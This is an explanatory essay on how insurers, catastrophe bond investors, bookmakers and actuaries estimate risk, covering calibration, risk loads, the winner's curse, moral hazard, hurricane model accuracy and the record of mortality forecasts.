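# Insurers, Actuaries and Betting Markets as Judges of Risk: When Money at Stake Produces Accurate Estimates

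## How a financial stake can reward or distort a judgement of risk

Insurers, bookmakers and some investors earn their living by putting numbers on uncertain events. A life insurer estimates how many of its customers will die in a given year, and a bookmaker estimates each horse's chance of winning a race. Buyers of a catastrophe bond estimate the chance of a specified disaster, such as a Florida hurricane, because they earn a high yield but lose their principal if the disaster occurs. All of them gain or lose money depending on whether their estimates prove right.

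A financial stake can reward someone for being right about a risk or for influencing what others believe about it. This distinction helps explain why some judges with money at stake are accurate and others with just as much at stake have gone badly wrong. A used-car dealer profits from what the buyer believes about a gearbox, whatever its condition, and people usually distrust judgements from someone in that position. An insurer that will have to pay the claims profits from estimating them correctly. The same insurer can have both interests. It may want to overstate a risk to the regulator who approves its prices, but to estimate that risk soberly when it chooses its customers.

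### Calibration and information

A single outcome rarely settles whether a probability was any good. If an event that a forecaster put at 10% happens, the forecaster may still have been right. The usual test pools many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with the frequencies, so that of the events given 10%, about one in ten happens. Suppose someone has given probabilities for 1,000 separate events and has used only three numbers:

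| Stated probability | Number of events | How many happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 52 | 10.4% |
| 30% | 300 | 88 | 29.3% |
| 70% | 200 | 141 | 70.5% |

This forecaster is well calibrated, but so is a rival who answers "28%" every time. Because 281 of the 1,000 events happened, the rival passes the same test by repeating the overall frequency, or base rate, without indicating which events are more likely. Statisticians call the missing quality sharpness or refinement. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe the aim of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. The Brier score, a common measure that is sensitive to both qualities, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better, and the first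 forecaster scores 0.150 while the rival scores 0.202. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) explains how the score splits into one part for calibration and one for sharpness.

*Calibeating* (2022) gives an extreme example in which it rains on every odd day and on no even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

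### What a stake pays for

People can also trade on such forecasts. A contract costs *q* dollars and pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A buyer gains 1 − *q* if the event happens and loses *q* if it doesn't, so a buyer who believes the probability is *p* expects a profit of *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*. At a price of 20 cents, a buyer who believes the chance is 30% expects to make 10 cents per contract.

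The trader's average profit over many such contracts depends on the true frequency. If that is 15%, the trader loses 5 cents a contract on average, even if the 30% estimate was sincere. A stake can therefore reward accuracy, because self-deception and wishful thinking lose money. Likewise, an insurer that overestimates a risk and prices too high loses customers, while one that underestimates it and prices too low attracts many customers whose claims deplete its capital.

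Calibration alone does not protect a trader from losing money. Suppose the two rain forecasters trade with each other, and the second will buy or sell at 50 cents every day because they honestly believe the chance of rain is 50%. The first buys a contract that is certain to pay $1 on odd days and sells one that is certain to pay nothing on even days. The second loses 50 cents every day, even though their forecasts stay calibrated.

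Insurers face adverse selection, in which the customers who most want cover at a given price are the ones for whom it is a bargain. Suppose half of all drivers have a 5% chance of a $10,000 claim each year and the other half have a 15% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $1,000, the average expected claim. The safer drivers, whose claims average $500 a year, leave for a rival that can identify them and charge them less. The remaining drivers' claims average $1,500, so the insurer loses money even though its 10% estimate was correct for drivers as a whole.

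### A price is not a probability

Take cover that pays $100m if an event with a 1% annual chance occurs. The expected loss, meaning the probability of a loss times its size, is $1m a year. An insurer charging $1m would break even over a very long run and earn nothing for the danger of losing $100m next year, so the cover may well sell for $2.5m. The extra $1.5m is the risk load, the part of the premium that pays for bearing uncertainty and tying up capital. Anyone who divided the price by the payout would get 2.5% and overstate the insurer's own estimate two and a half times. (A bookmaker's odds contain a margin too.)

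For car insurance the load is small, because a company with a million policies can predict its total claims closely. Reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers, cover rare and enormous losses and need far more capital behind each dollar of expected loss. In *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, Lane and Mahul (2008) found that investors in about 250 catastrophe bonds received 2.69 times the expected loss over the long term. The multiple was 2.29 for bonds issued in the spring of 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The multiple tends to be largest where the expected loss is smallest (Bodoff and Gan, 2021), so a price is a particularly poor guide to the probability of the rarest disasters.

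Prices can also change when beliefs about the risk do not. Between 2003 and 2007 the reinsurer Swiss Re sold bonds four times on almost the same risk. The modelled expected loss was 4.86% a year for the first two sales and 5.04% for the last two, but investors received 15.25%, 12%, 17.5% and 14%. Someone who inferred the danger from those prices would have concluded that it rose by almost half between 2005 and 2006. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* examines 25 years of contracts and finds that after a disaster the supply of capital affects prices more than any change in expected losses does. Claims drain the reinsurers' funds, and those that still have money can charge more. Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, considered eight explanations for the high premiums and thought the most convincing was this shortage of capital, together with the market power of established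 reinsurers.

Even a betting price with no load in it may not equal the bettors' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2004 for traders who care only about expected profit. Suppose they have equal budgets and each stakes everything on whichever side looks profitable. At a price of 60 cents, a buyer risks 60 cents a contract and a seller risks 40, so each seller can afford more contracts than each buyer. The two sides balance only when 60% of the traders put the chance above 60% and the other 40% put it below. The average belief could then be as low as 36%, if the buyers are barely persuaded and the sellers think the event impossible, or as high as 84% in the opposite case. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, however, finds that prices usually lie close to the average belief in a broad class of models. How close depends on how the traders' views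 are spread and how much they dislike risk.

A party's belief about a risk, the price it charges and its exposure (what it will itself pay if the event happens) are separate things. Suppose the insurer that sold $100m of cover for $2.5m passes nine-tenths of the risk to a reinsurer. Its exposure drops from $100m to $10m, but its belief and its price do not change. Outsiders can still use the price to put an upper limit on the insurer's belief, since a seller who wants a profit must think the chance of the event is below 2.5%. This inference holds only if the seller will bear the loss.

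### How the discipline fails

Careful and honest insurers can lose money through competition alone. When several bid for one customer, the customer takes the lowest quote, which tends to come from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk. This is called the winner's curse. The GIRO Working Party's *Winner's Curse* (2009), written by a group of British actuaries, simulates insurers whose estimates contain errors but no bias, and are equally accurate however many insurers compete. Each quotes 100 on average, give or take about 10, and aims to pay out 70% of its premiums in claims. A lone insurer meets this target. With two insurers, the winning quote averages 94.39 and claims take 74.2% of premiums. With ten, the winning quote averages 84.57 and claims take 82.8%.

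The remedy is for insurers to quote above their honest estimates. Smith (2024), in *Insurance Ratemaking and Auction Theory*, works through a case with two insurers bidding to cover an employer's workplace injuries, each holding half of the relevant evidence. If both quote the rate their own evidence supports, they lose 8.3% on average. An insurer whose evidence points to the lowest possible rate, $1.50 per $100 of payroll, should quote $2.00, because winning at $1.50 would be a sign that its rival had seen something worse. A monopolist does not have this problem, because its high and low errors cancel out. The insurers in Smith's model are indifferent to risk, so this gap between belief and price is in addition to any risk load.

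Insurers are slow to learn from the winner's curse in long-tail liability, where claims may arrive years or decades after the premium. *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) puts the average delay at five years or more for lines such as product liability. At the end of 1989, American insurers had still not paid 11.8% of the losses they reported from accidents in 1980. In the meantime, an insurer's profit depends on its reserve, the money it sets aside for claims it expects to pay later. The insurer forecasts those claims itself, so for the first few years its results depend on its own judgement of the risks it has insured.

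Insurers of rare events get slow feedback on their estimates, even when claims are made promptly. In the earlier example of $100m of cover sold for $2.5m a year, suppose the true chance of a claim is 3% a year, three times what the insurer believes. The insurer is then losing an average of $500,000 a year. But the chance of ten years without a claim is 0.97 to the tenth power, or 74%, so the insurer will probably end the decade with $25m in premiums and a reputation for shrewdness. An underwriter whose bonus depends on each year's premiums will have received ten bonuses for selling underpriced cover.

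That underwriter also judges a risk that someone else pays for. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk, or less care, because they do not bear the full cost of a loss. Buying insurance can have this effect. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an insurer that cannot observe how well an electricity company trains the operators of its nuclear plant. The premium cannot depend on the training, so the company has less reason to do it well.

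Insurers face the same temptation. Harrington and Danzon give reasons why an owner with little to lose might sell liability cover too cheaply. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. When an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay many of its claims with money collected from other insurers, regardless of who took the risks, so customers have little reason to check whether an insurer is sound. Insurers also collect premiums years before they pay the claims. Harrington and Danzon then tested whether this moral hazard or the winner's curse better explained the American price war of 1980–82. They compared how much each firm later had to raise its first estimate of claims and how fast its premiums had grown. Firms that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers generally had larger revisions and faster growth, while mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, had smaller revisions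 and slower growth. Inexperienced firms, which were the most likely to suffer the winner's curse, did not consistently stand out. The evidence favours moral hazard, though inexperience is only a rough measure of poor information, and losses also rose across the industry in ways that few firms foresaw.

The two failures can be hard to tell apart in a single case. The GIRO Working Party cites HIH, an Australian insurer that undercut its rivals on liability cover for years and then collapsed, as an extreme example of the winner's curse. But the working party also says HIH kept its prices low because it needed cash to meet mounting losses, so it looks more like a firm with nothing left to lose than one that misjudged the risk.

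### Losses larger than the payer's assets

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell observes that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. For any party that cares only about its own money, the expected cost of a risk is therefore

private cost = *p* × min(assets, harm)

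where *p* is the probability of the accident and "min" takes the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose a firm with assets of $10bn runs a 1% risk of doing $1,000bn of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1,000bn, or $10bn. The firm's expected private cost is 1% of $10bn, or $100m, a hundredth as much.

The gap affects how much care the firm takes. A safety measure that halved the probability of an accident would prevent $5bn of expected harm but save the firm only $50m, so the firm would decline it if it cost $80m. This assumes strict liability, under which the firm must pay whenever it causes an accident. Shavell shows that the liability rule matters, because under a negligence rule a firm that takes due care owes nothing. If courts treated the $80m measure as due care, adopting it would remove the firm's entire $100m of expected liability, so the firm would buy it. If the measure cost $500m,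 the firm would decline it under either rule.

Insurance does not easily close the gap. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, and Shavell concludes that such a person may rationally buy none. The firm in the example is in a far worse position, because full cover for its $1,000bn risk would cost $10bn even with no load, which is everything it owns.

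The same cap limits what an accurate estimate is worth to the firm. If better research showed that the chance of the accident was 2% rather than 1%, the expected harm would rise by $10bn, but the firm's expected cost would rise by only $100m.

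## Catastrophe bonds and the pricing of hurricanes and earthquakes

Investors in a catastrophe bond hand over the full amount of the cover before it begins, which avoids the problem of their being unable to pay after a disaster. The bonds also make estimates of risk unusually easy to check, because each comes with a calculated expected loss and its investors usually know within a few years how much they lost.

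The catastrophe bond market stood at more than $66bn in November 2026, according to *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026). Most of the bonds cover hurricanes and earthquakes, but the trade news site Artemis lists two World Bank bonds that lost $132.5m to Covid-19. Some people have also proposed similar bonds for AI disasters.

### How a model turns storms into an expected loss

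Insurers used to price hurricane cover largely from past claims. Big storms are rare, so a few decades of claims contain little information about the worst ones, and old claims don't include houses built since. Hurricane Andrew exposed this weakness when it struck Florida in 1992, costing insurers about $15bn and bankrupting several of them. After Andrew, the industry came to rely on simulation models, which specialist firms had been selling since the late 1980s.

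Tomunen (2019), in *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk*, describes the four parts of a catastrophe model. Climate scientists and seismologists compile the hazard module, a large catalogue of possible storms or earthquakes and their probabilities. The inventory module lists the insured buildings, with their locations, materials and replacement costs. The engineering module estimates the damage, for example that a certain wind speed would destroy half the value of a wooden house. The financial module applies the policy terms. If that house is worth $400,000 and the owner bears the first $10,000 of any claim, the insurer loses $190,000. Adding up the losses on every building in each of thousands of simulated years gives a distribution of what the insurer might have to pay.

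The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance-Linked Securities and Catastrophe Bonds* (2022) gives the example of a fictional insurer of coastal homes. The insurer pays the first $100m of losses itself and buys ordinary reinsurance for the next $700m. For losses between $800m and $1bn, reinsurers cover 40% and a catastrophe bond covers 60%, up to $120m. In the example's model, losses have a 1.11% chance of exceeding $800m in a given year and a 1.00% chance of exceeding $1bn.

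Suppose those figures come from 10,000 simulated years. In 100 of the years, the bond's investors lose everything. In another 11 they lose part of their money, say half on average. The expected loss is then

(100 × 100% + 11 × 50%) ÷ 10,000 = 1.055% a year,

or about $1.27m on a bond of $120m.

The expected loss on a bond covering American hurricanes depends on the assumed temperature of the Atlantic, because a warmer sea seems to produce more storms. Since 2006, modellers have calculated two expected losses, one using the long-run average temperature and the other a warm sea. Lane (2026), in *Good News, Bad News and Old News*, finds that assuming a warm sea instead of the long-run average raised the estimated chance of a loss by almost 25% in 2006 but by only 9.2% in 2025. The assumption barely changes the estimate of how severe a loss would be.

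### Who pays whom

An insurer that wants cover, called the sponsor, sets up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors pay that company $120m, which it holds as collateral in safe assets such as Treasury money market funds. Each year the sponsor pays a premium, say 4% or $4.8m, and the company passes it to the investors along with the interest on the collateral. The premium is called the spread, and the premium and interest together are the coupon. If no qualifying disaster happens in about three years, the investors get their $120m back. If a hurricane costs the sponsor $900m, the bond pays the sponsor 60% of the $100m above the $800m threshold, or $60m, and the investors get back the remaining $60m.

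Investors in a catastrophe bond can lose money without any natural disaster if the collateral loses value. Before 2008, investment banks often guaranteed that value, and Lehman Brothers was the guarantor for four bonds when it collapsed. Investors in all four lost money, including $72m on one $100m bond.

The trigger is the condition that makes a bond pay out. A parametric trigger uses a physical measurement, such as wind speed at a weather station, and can be quick to settle. One bond paid the Mexican government $150m five weeks after an earthquake in 2017. But the sponsor's losses may not match the measurement, so it can suffer a disaster and receive nothing. An indemnity trigger avoids this mismatch by paying according to the sponsor's actual claims, but it takes longer. A Florida insurer took about 30 months to finish collecting on one of its bonds after Hurricane Irma. Indemnity triggers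 also create some moral hazard, because a sponsor can settle claims generously when investors are paying. Other bonds use an estimate of the whole industry's losses, or run physical measurements through a model.

The sponsor also hires the firm that calculates the expected loss. This is awkward because a lower figure makes the bond look safer and helps the sponsor pay a smaller spread. If the figure is too low, the investors lose principal, while the modelling firm loses at most some reputation. Investors can often get a second estimate, though, because only three firms had modelled virtually all of the bonds when Tomunen wrote, and each may recalculate the others' figures.

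Most buyers of catastrophe bonds are specialist funds, which invest mainly on behalf of pension funds. A modelling firm makes the initial estimate of the risk, a fund manager decides whether to accept the price, and the manager's clients bear most of the loss if the estimate is wrong.

### Modelled and recorded losses since 2001

If sponsors' money had persuaded modellers to underestimate the risk, actual losses should have exceeded modelled ones. Morton Lane has been comparing the two for more than a decade. He has a stake in the subject, since his firm, Lane Financial, is a consultancy and broker-dealer in these securities, and he gets much of his data from brokers and the modelling firm AIR. *The ILS loss experience* (Lane, 2022) presents a version of this work in an academic journal.

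*ILS Losses 2022* (Lane and Beckwith, 2023) gives the fullest account, covering insurance-linked securities (ILS) from 2001 to 2022. The models implied losses of $7,668m over that period, and recorded losses were $5,308m, or 69% of that. The number of bonds affected was much closer, with 71 implied to lose money and 73 doing so, but over the last ten years the corresponding figures were 52 and 68.

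Subtracting the shorter periods from the longer ones shows how the overall count came out so well:

| Years | Bonds that should have lost money, by the models | Bonds that did |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | 19 | 5 |
| 2013–2017 | 19 | 26 |
| 2018–2022 | 33 | 42 |
| All 22 years | 71 | 73 |

The models' figure was nearly four times too high in the first 12 years and about a quarter too low in the next ten, and the errors happened to cancel.

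The amounts lost were spread even more unevenly across years. In 12 of the 22 years, no bond lost anything, and losses exceeded the modelled figure in only five. More than two-thirds of the recorded losses came in 2017, 2018 and 2022.

Lane and Beckwith thought that total was too low and made the models look worse than they were. Of the $5,308m, $2,259m was an estimate from the market prices of bonds that had not yet finished paying out. Three months after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, the prices of the affected bonds implied that investors would lose 33.7% of their principal on average, while the models implied 78.6%. In earlier disasters, the affected bonds had lost 80.9%, close to the modelled 75.1%. Prices had also been slow to fall before. At the end of 2017, after hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, they implied a loss of nearly 50%, and that figure rose by 20 percentage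 points over the next 18 months.

Lane and Beckwith blamed the way the bonds trade. Investors avoid selling at a loss until they have to, and dealers may not lower their quotes until they see an actual sale. Overpriced bonds are also almost impossible to sell short. Lane and Beckwith made three estimates of the losses in 2022: $1,163m from market prices, $1,778m from the bonds' usual share of insured losses worldwide, and $2,713m from the models' figure for severity. Their best guess was the average, $1,885m, which would have brought the 22-year total to about $6,030m, still 21% below the modelled figure.

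Instead, the recorded total fell to $4,958m a year later, according to Artemis' *Cat bond performance ahead of expectations, as losses continue to lag*, against modelled losses of about $7.7bn, or $8.3bn on the warm-sea version. (The earlier $7,668m appears to be closer to a warm-sea figure.) Some of the bonds that Ian had seemed to damage recovered. Lane and Beckwith had provisionally estimated a $30m loss on one that repaid its investors in full. Prices at the end of 2022 had therefore been too pessimistic overall, and Lane's correction was in the wrong direction. Lane Financial acknowledged that the models might be too cautious, that its own method or the market's prices might be wrong, or that investors might have been lucky.

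Its earlier findings were different. In 2012 it found the models almost exactly right, with actual losses of $644m against modelled losses of $622m to $669m (Artemis, *Modelled expected loss figures for catastrophe bonds close to reality*). After the hurricanes and Californian wildfires of 2017 and 2018, it put losses at $2,446m, against modelled losses of at most $2,276m, and suggested that the models were about 7.5% too low (Artemis, *Risk models may under-estimate real ILS market losses*). The gap was much wider for wildfire, which modellers understood less well than hurricanes.

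Part of this change of view probably comes from a change in how expected losses were counted. The 2012 comparison multiplied the value of all the bonds by a single year's expected loss ($39.6bn × 1.57% = $622m), although a typical bond runs for about three years. The 2023 study counts every year of cover. The modelled total more than tripled between the wildfire report and the 2023 study, from $2,276m to $7,668m. Four more years of a market of about $30bn, with an expected loss of around 2.5% a year, would account for only about $3bn of that increase. On the newer count, the models seem to have overestimated losses in the early years rather than matched them exactly, and the 7.5% shortfall may not have existed.

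### What 22 years can prove

The 73 bonds are weaker evidence than 73 independent cases would be, because one storm can hit dozens of bonds at once. At the end of 2022, Lane and Beckwith listed 24 that Hurricane Ian appeared to have damaged. If Ian had turned out to sea, the count would have been about 49 against an expected 71, and the models would have looked far too pessimistic.

Counting years is fairer. Losses exceeded the modelled figure in five of 22 years. If each year is independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true chance of such a year runs from about 8% to 45%. A modeller could therefore be badly wrong about how often bad years come and still be consistent with this record.

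Estimates of earthquake risk are harder to check. Bonds have paid out for earthquakes in Japan, Mexico and Peru, but Artemis lists no payout for one in the United States, where the market has sold a lot of cover. Suppose a model puts the chance of a damaging Californian earthquake at 2% a year. The chance of 22 quiet years is 64% if the model is right and 41% if the true figure is 4%, so those quiet years would favour the model by odds of only about three to two.

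Tomunen separately checked 675 bonds from 2003 to 2018 and found that realised losses were very close to the modelled ones, but with large standard errors. The average bond paid a spread of 7.3% a year against a modelled expected loss of 2.3%. Tomunen calculated that if the spread were investors' own accurate estimate of expected losses, there would have been only a 2.4% chance of losses as small as those that occurred. The record therefore gives good reason to reject the idea that modellers understated the risk threefold, but it can't settle whether their estimates were 20% too high or too low.

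### Why prices rise after disasters

Investors therefore received about three times the modelled expected loss on average, and most of the difference was risk load. The size of the load depends heavily on recent disasters. In 2012, the year after the Tohoku earthquake in Japan, new bonds paid 9.57% against a warm-sea expected loss of 2.11%, a multiple of 4.5. By 2014 they paid 4.76% against 1.74%, a multiple of 2.7. The 2014 bonds were slightly safer, which should have raised the multiple, since Bodoff and Gan found that safer bonds carry larger ones.

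Capital also fell and spreads rose around Hurricane Ian. The broker Aon estimates that reinsurers' capital worldwide fell from $675bn in 2021 to $575bn in 2022. Rising interest rates caused much of the fall by cutting the value of reinsurers' investments. Spreads reached a record in 2023, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond spreads hit all-time-high in 2023* (2023), although the average expected loss of new bonds had not risen. Capital had recovered to $735bn by mid-2025, and spreads came down.

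Tomunen attributes the premium on catastrophe bonds to the investors who set their prices being badly placed to bear the risk. A hurricane that costs investors a few billion dollars should carry almost no risk load if the world's pension funds each hold a little of the risk. But outside investors mostly buy through specialist funds, which own little except disaster risk, so a single bad season hurts the whole portfolio. He found that 71% of the variation in bonds' expected returns depended on how strongly each bond's losses coincided with those of the whole catastrophe bond market. On this account, a bond on a Florida hurricane pays more than one on a Peruvian earthquake with the same expected loss, because the funds already hold so much Florida risk. The premium fell after the financial crisis as pension funds put more money into the specialist funds.

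Changes in investors' beliefs may also explain some of the cycle. After a run of bad years, some investors said the models were wrong, and they may have demanded higher spreads as a result. The modelled expected loss does not capture such doubts. Capital still seems to be the larger influence, since Froot and others had found the same pattern in ordinary reinsurance long before.

Low prices also need not mean that fund managers think the risk is low. Lane and Beckwith (2025), in *ILS Total Returns 2026*, contrast the funds with Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, which sells reinsurance when prices are high and steps back when they are poor. Most funds cannot step back, because their clients would take their money elsewhere and the funds would lose their place in the market when prices recovered. So they buy even at prices they consider poor, though they may shift towards safer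 bonds.

Outsiders can infer only an upper limit on investors' estimate of the risk from the spread, as they can from an insurer's price. They cannot tell which of the modellers' two sea temperatures investors trust because, as Lane points out, an investor receives the same premium whichever figure they believe.

Losses have been light since Hurricane Ian. The reinsurers in S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* lost about $14.5bn to natural catastrophes in 2025, against a budget of $21.5bn. It was the third year running that they stayed within budget. The 2026 Atlantic hurricane season was the quietest since 1983, according to Willard (2026), in *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026) reported that a large inflow of new money had driven the risk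 load back to pre-Ian levels by February 2026.

Lane and Beckwith put the multiple at 2.13 at the end of 2025, at or below the bottom of the previous 25 years' range for bonds of comparable risk. It rose to about 2.4 by March 2026, but the recovery did not last. Artemis (2026), citing figures from the fund manager Plenum Investments, reported an average spread of 5.05% at the end of August, even though the modelled expected loss was then the highest since Plenum's series began in 2010. In *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, Evans (2026) reported that October's spreads were the lowest since that year, and they fell again in November despite a slight rise in the last week.

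## Actuaries' forecasts of mortality and longevity

Actuaries, who calculate probabilities and reserves for insurers and pension schemes, can check their mortality forecasts against hundreds of thousands of deaths every year, whereas modellers of hurricane risk have had only a few bad years against which to check theirs. Insurers use mortality forecasts to price life insurance, which pays out when the customer dies, and annuities, which pay the buyer an income for life. Forecasts for the next year or two are usually good, but forecasts over decades have repeatedly been wrong.

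### Life tables and life expectancy

A mortality rate is the proportion of people of a given age who die within a year. A life table lists this rate for every age and shows how many of a starting group survive to each birthday. If 10% of men aged 85 die within a year and 11% of those aged 86 do, then of 1,000 men aged 85, 900 reach 86 and 801 reach 87. To calculate life expectancy at 85, an actuary continues until nobody is left, adds up the years lived after 85 and divides by 1,000.

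Period life expectancy uses death rates from a single calendar year. It needs no forecast, but death rates will have changed by the time a woman who is 26 today turns 80. Cohort life expectancy uses the rates that actuaries expect her to face at each age. In *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that a woman aged 26 in 2026 has 58.0 years left on the period measure and 62.6 on the cohort measure, a difference of 4.6 years that depends entirely on the forecast.

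### Why next year is easier than 2050

A life insurer with 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying next year, expects 1,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total should fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. With a million customers, the total would usually be within 2% of the forecast.

Deaths are not always independent. An epidemic creates accumulation risk, the danger that one event triggers claims on many policies at once. Age-adjusted mortality in England and Wales was about 10% higher in 2020 than the 2015–2019 average, according to the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a company owned by the British actuaries' professional body. For the insurer above, a 10% rise would mean 100 extra deaths, more than three standard deviations. That would be a bad year, but a hurricane can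 raise claims by much more for an insurer of coastal homes.

An error in the trend also affects every customer, so having more customers does not reduce it, and the error grows over time. Suppose the insurer expects death rates to fall by 1% a year and they fall by 2%. In the first year there are about ten fewer deaths than expected, a difference too small to tell from chance. After 25 years, death rates are 22% below the forecast.

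### Two ways of projecting the trend

Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published the best-known statistical method for projecting mortality in 1992. Their model is

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t)

where m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term, a(x), is the typical level of mortality at each age on the logarithmic scale. The index k(t) is a single number for each year that tracks mortality as a whole, and b(x) measures how strongly each age responds when the index moves. Suppose k falls by 1 every year, and b is 0.015 at age 70 and 0.005 at age 90. Death rates then fall by about 1.5% a year at 70 and 0.5% a year at 90.

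Statisticians estimate all three quantities from past data. To make a forecast, they usually assume that k will keep changing at its average past rate and leave a and b unchanged. The forecaster's main judgement is therefore which past years to include. The model also assumes that the relative rates of improvement at different ages stay fixed, so it cannot represent a generation that is unusually healthy throughout its life. Britain has had such a generation: people born between 1925 and 1945 saw larger falls in mortality than those born just before or after them.

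Waldron (2005), in *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections*, describes two tests of the Lee–Carter model. Lee and Timothy Miller ran it on American data as though they were forecasting from 1945 onwards. It tended to predict too little improvement, but its forecasts of life expectancy in 1998 were always within two years of the actual figure. It also did better than the official American forecasts made since 1950. This was easier than real forecasting, because Lee and Carter already knew the broad course of 20th-century mortality when they designed the model. The UK Government Actuary's Department, which advises the government on pensions, found that its own method performed better than a version of Lee–Carter, particularly in dealing with differences between generations.

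Many British insurers and pension schemes use the CMI's model, which estimates how fast death rates are currently improving at each age and separates the effects of age, calendar year and generation. It then blends these rates gradually into a long-term rate of improvement. The main difference from Lee–Carter is that users choose the long-term rate themselves. The CMI uses 1.5% a year in its illustrations because many users choose that figure, but it does not recommend a rate. Two insurers with the same data can therefore estimate different life expectancies.

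Including generations in a model also causes problems. *Revisiting UK Mortality Projections* (Anderson, 2024), written for the reinsurer RGA, examined the default version of the 2023 model, which projected that mortality would worsen for decades among men then aged 50 to 70. An unusual number of men in this generation, mostly poorer ones, died from drug overdoses, self-harm and similar causes in the early 1990s, and the model can carry a generation's effect forward for up to 40 years. Anderson doubted that those deaths revealed much about the survivors' risk of heart disease or dementia in old age. If Anderson is right, an insurer that accepted the default would set aside too little for its younger pensioners.

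### Missed turning points in American mortality

Every year the trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, publish projections of its finances, so their past forecasts of life expectancy are on record. Five actuaries at the Social Security Administration reviewed them in *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports* (2015). Mortality at ages 65 and over had improved in fits and starts:

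| Period | Average yearly fall in death rates at 65 and over |
|---|---|
| 1954–1968 | 0.02% |
| 1968–1982 | 1.86% |
| 1982–1999 | 0.25% |
| 1999–2010 | 1.62% |

The projections largely extended recent experience, so they missed each change in trend. The 1982 and 1987 reports followed a period of fast improvement, which coincided with the introduction of public health insurance for the old and the poor, and they overestimated life expectancy. The 2007 report followed a slow period and underestimated it. If the actuaries had simply applied the 1.86% annual rate of improvement to the years 1982 to 1999, they would have expected death rates to fall by 27%, but the actual fall was about 4%.

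Actuaries also learn late that a mortality trend has changed. Near-term projections start about four years before each report because the latest complete data are that old. The 2026 report uses a life table for 2023 (Social Security Administration, *Actuarial Life Table*, 2026). It then takes several more years to distinguish a new trend from a couple of unusual winters.

Waldron compared successive reports' forecasts of remaining life expectancy at 65 in the year 2000 with what it turned out to be. A selection of the errors, in years, shows how they changed:

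| Year of report | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| 1966 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 1974 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| 1980 | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| 1987 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| 1997 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

A 65-year-old American woman in 2000 could expect to live about 19 more years, so the 1980 report's error of 2.3 years equals about 12% of her expected pension payments. The report's error for men was much smaller because their mortality improvement slowed less after 1982.

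The errors changed direction, which makes a political motive unlikely. A government that wanted to flatter its finances would underestimate longevity, because shorter lives make a pension system look cheaper. The early reports did underestimate it, but the reports of the 1980s overestimated it for women, which made the system look more expensive.

Experts disagree about the cause of the errors. The demographer John Wilmoth blamed forecasters for relying on too short a period of the past, while S. Jay Olshansky blamed extrapolation itself. The four rates above give Wilmoth some support. An actuary in 1982 who used the average since 1954, about 0.94% a year, would have come close to the 0.79% average of the next 28 years. But that forecast would have been far too optimistic for the first 17 of those years, and the actuary could not have known that the next 28 would again contain one slow period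 and one fast one. The Social Security Administration's actuaries warn against assuming that a past average will continue.

### Britain's forecasts before and after 2011

In the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, British forecasters usually underestimated how quickly mortality would fall, especially among older men, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026). Much of the fall came from better prevention and treatment of heart disease. Keilman (2018), in *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy*, found the same pattern in official forecasts from Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Forecasters gave too much weight to the slow progress of the 1950s and early 1960s, and those in all five countries assumed at some point that life expectancy would soon reach a ceiling. Keilman calls this reliance on recent data "assumption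 drag".

Average mortality improvement in England and Wales then slowed, from more than 2% a year for most of 2002–2011 to around 0.5% in the five-year periods ending in 2015 to 2019, according to the CMI. Forecasters had by then adjusted to fast improvement and were too optimistic, even before the pandemic. In 2010 the ONS projected that children born in 2023 would live more than five years longer than it now expects, as Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy projections* reported. It now expects 90.0 years for the girls and 86.7 for the boys. In 2018, when the British slowdown was about seven years old, Keilman was still warning that official forecasts were too cautious about future improvement, though most of his evidence was from Norway.

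The pandemic then gave actuaries two or three years of data that they could neither ignore nor project forward. The CMI let users of its 2020 model place little or no weight on exceptional years, and in the 2024 version it added a separate term for the pandemic. Mortality in 2025 was 6% below the 2015–2019 average, though among people aged 20 to 59 it was 2% above that average. By the end of June, mortality in 2026 was running 2.4% below 2025, according to the CMI's *England & Wales mortality monitor* (2026). The first three quarters had the lowest mortality on record for both men and women (Professional Pensions' *Mortality rates in 2026 continue to hit record lows, CMI finds* (2026)).

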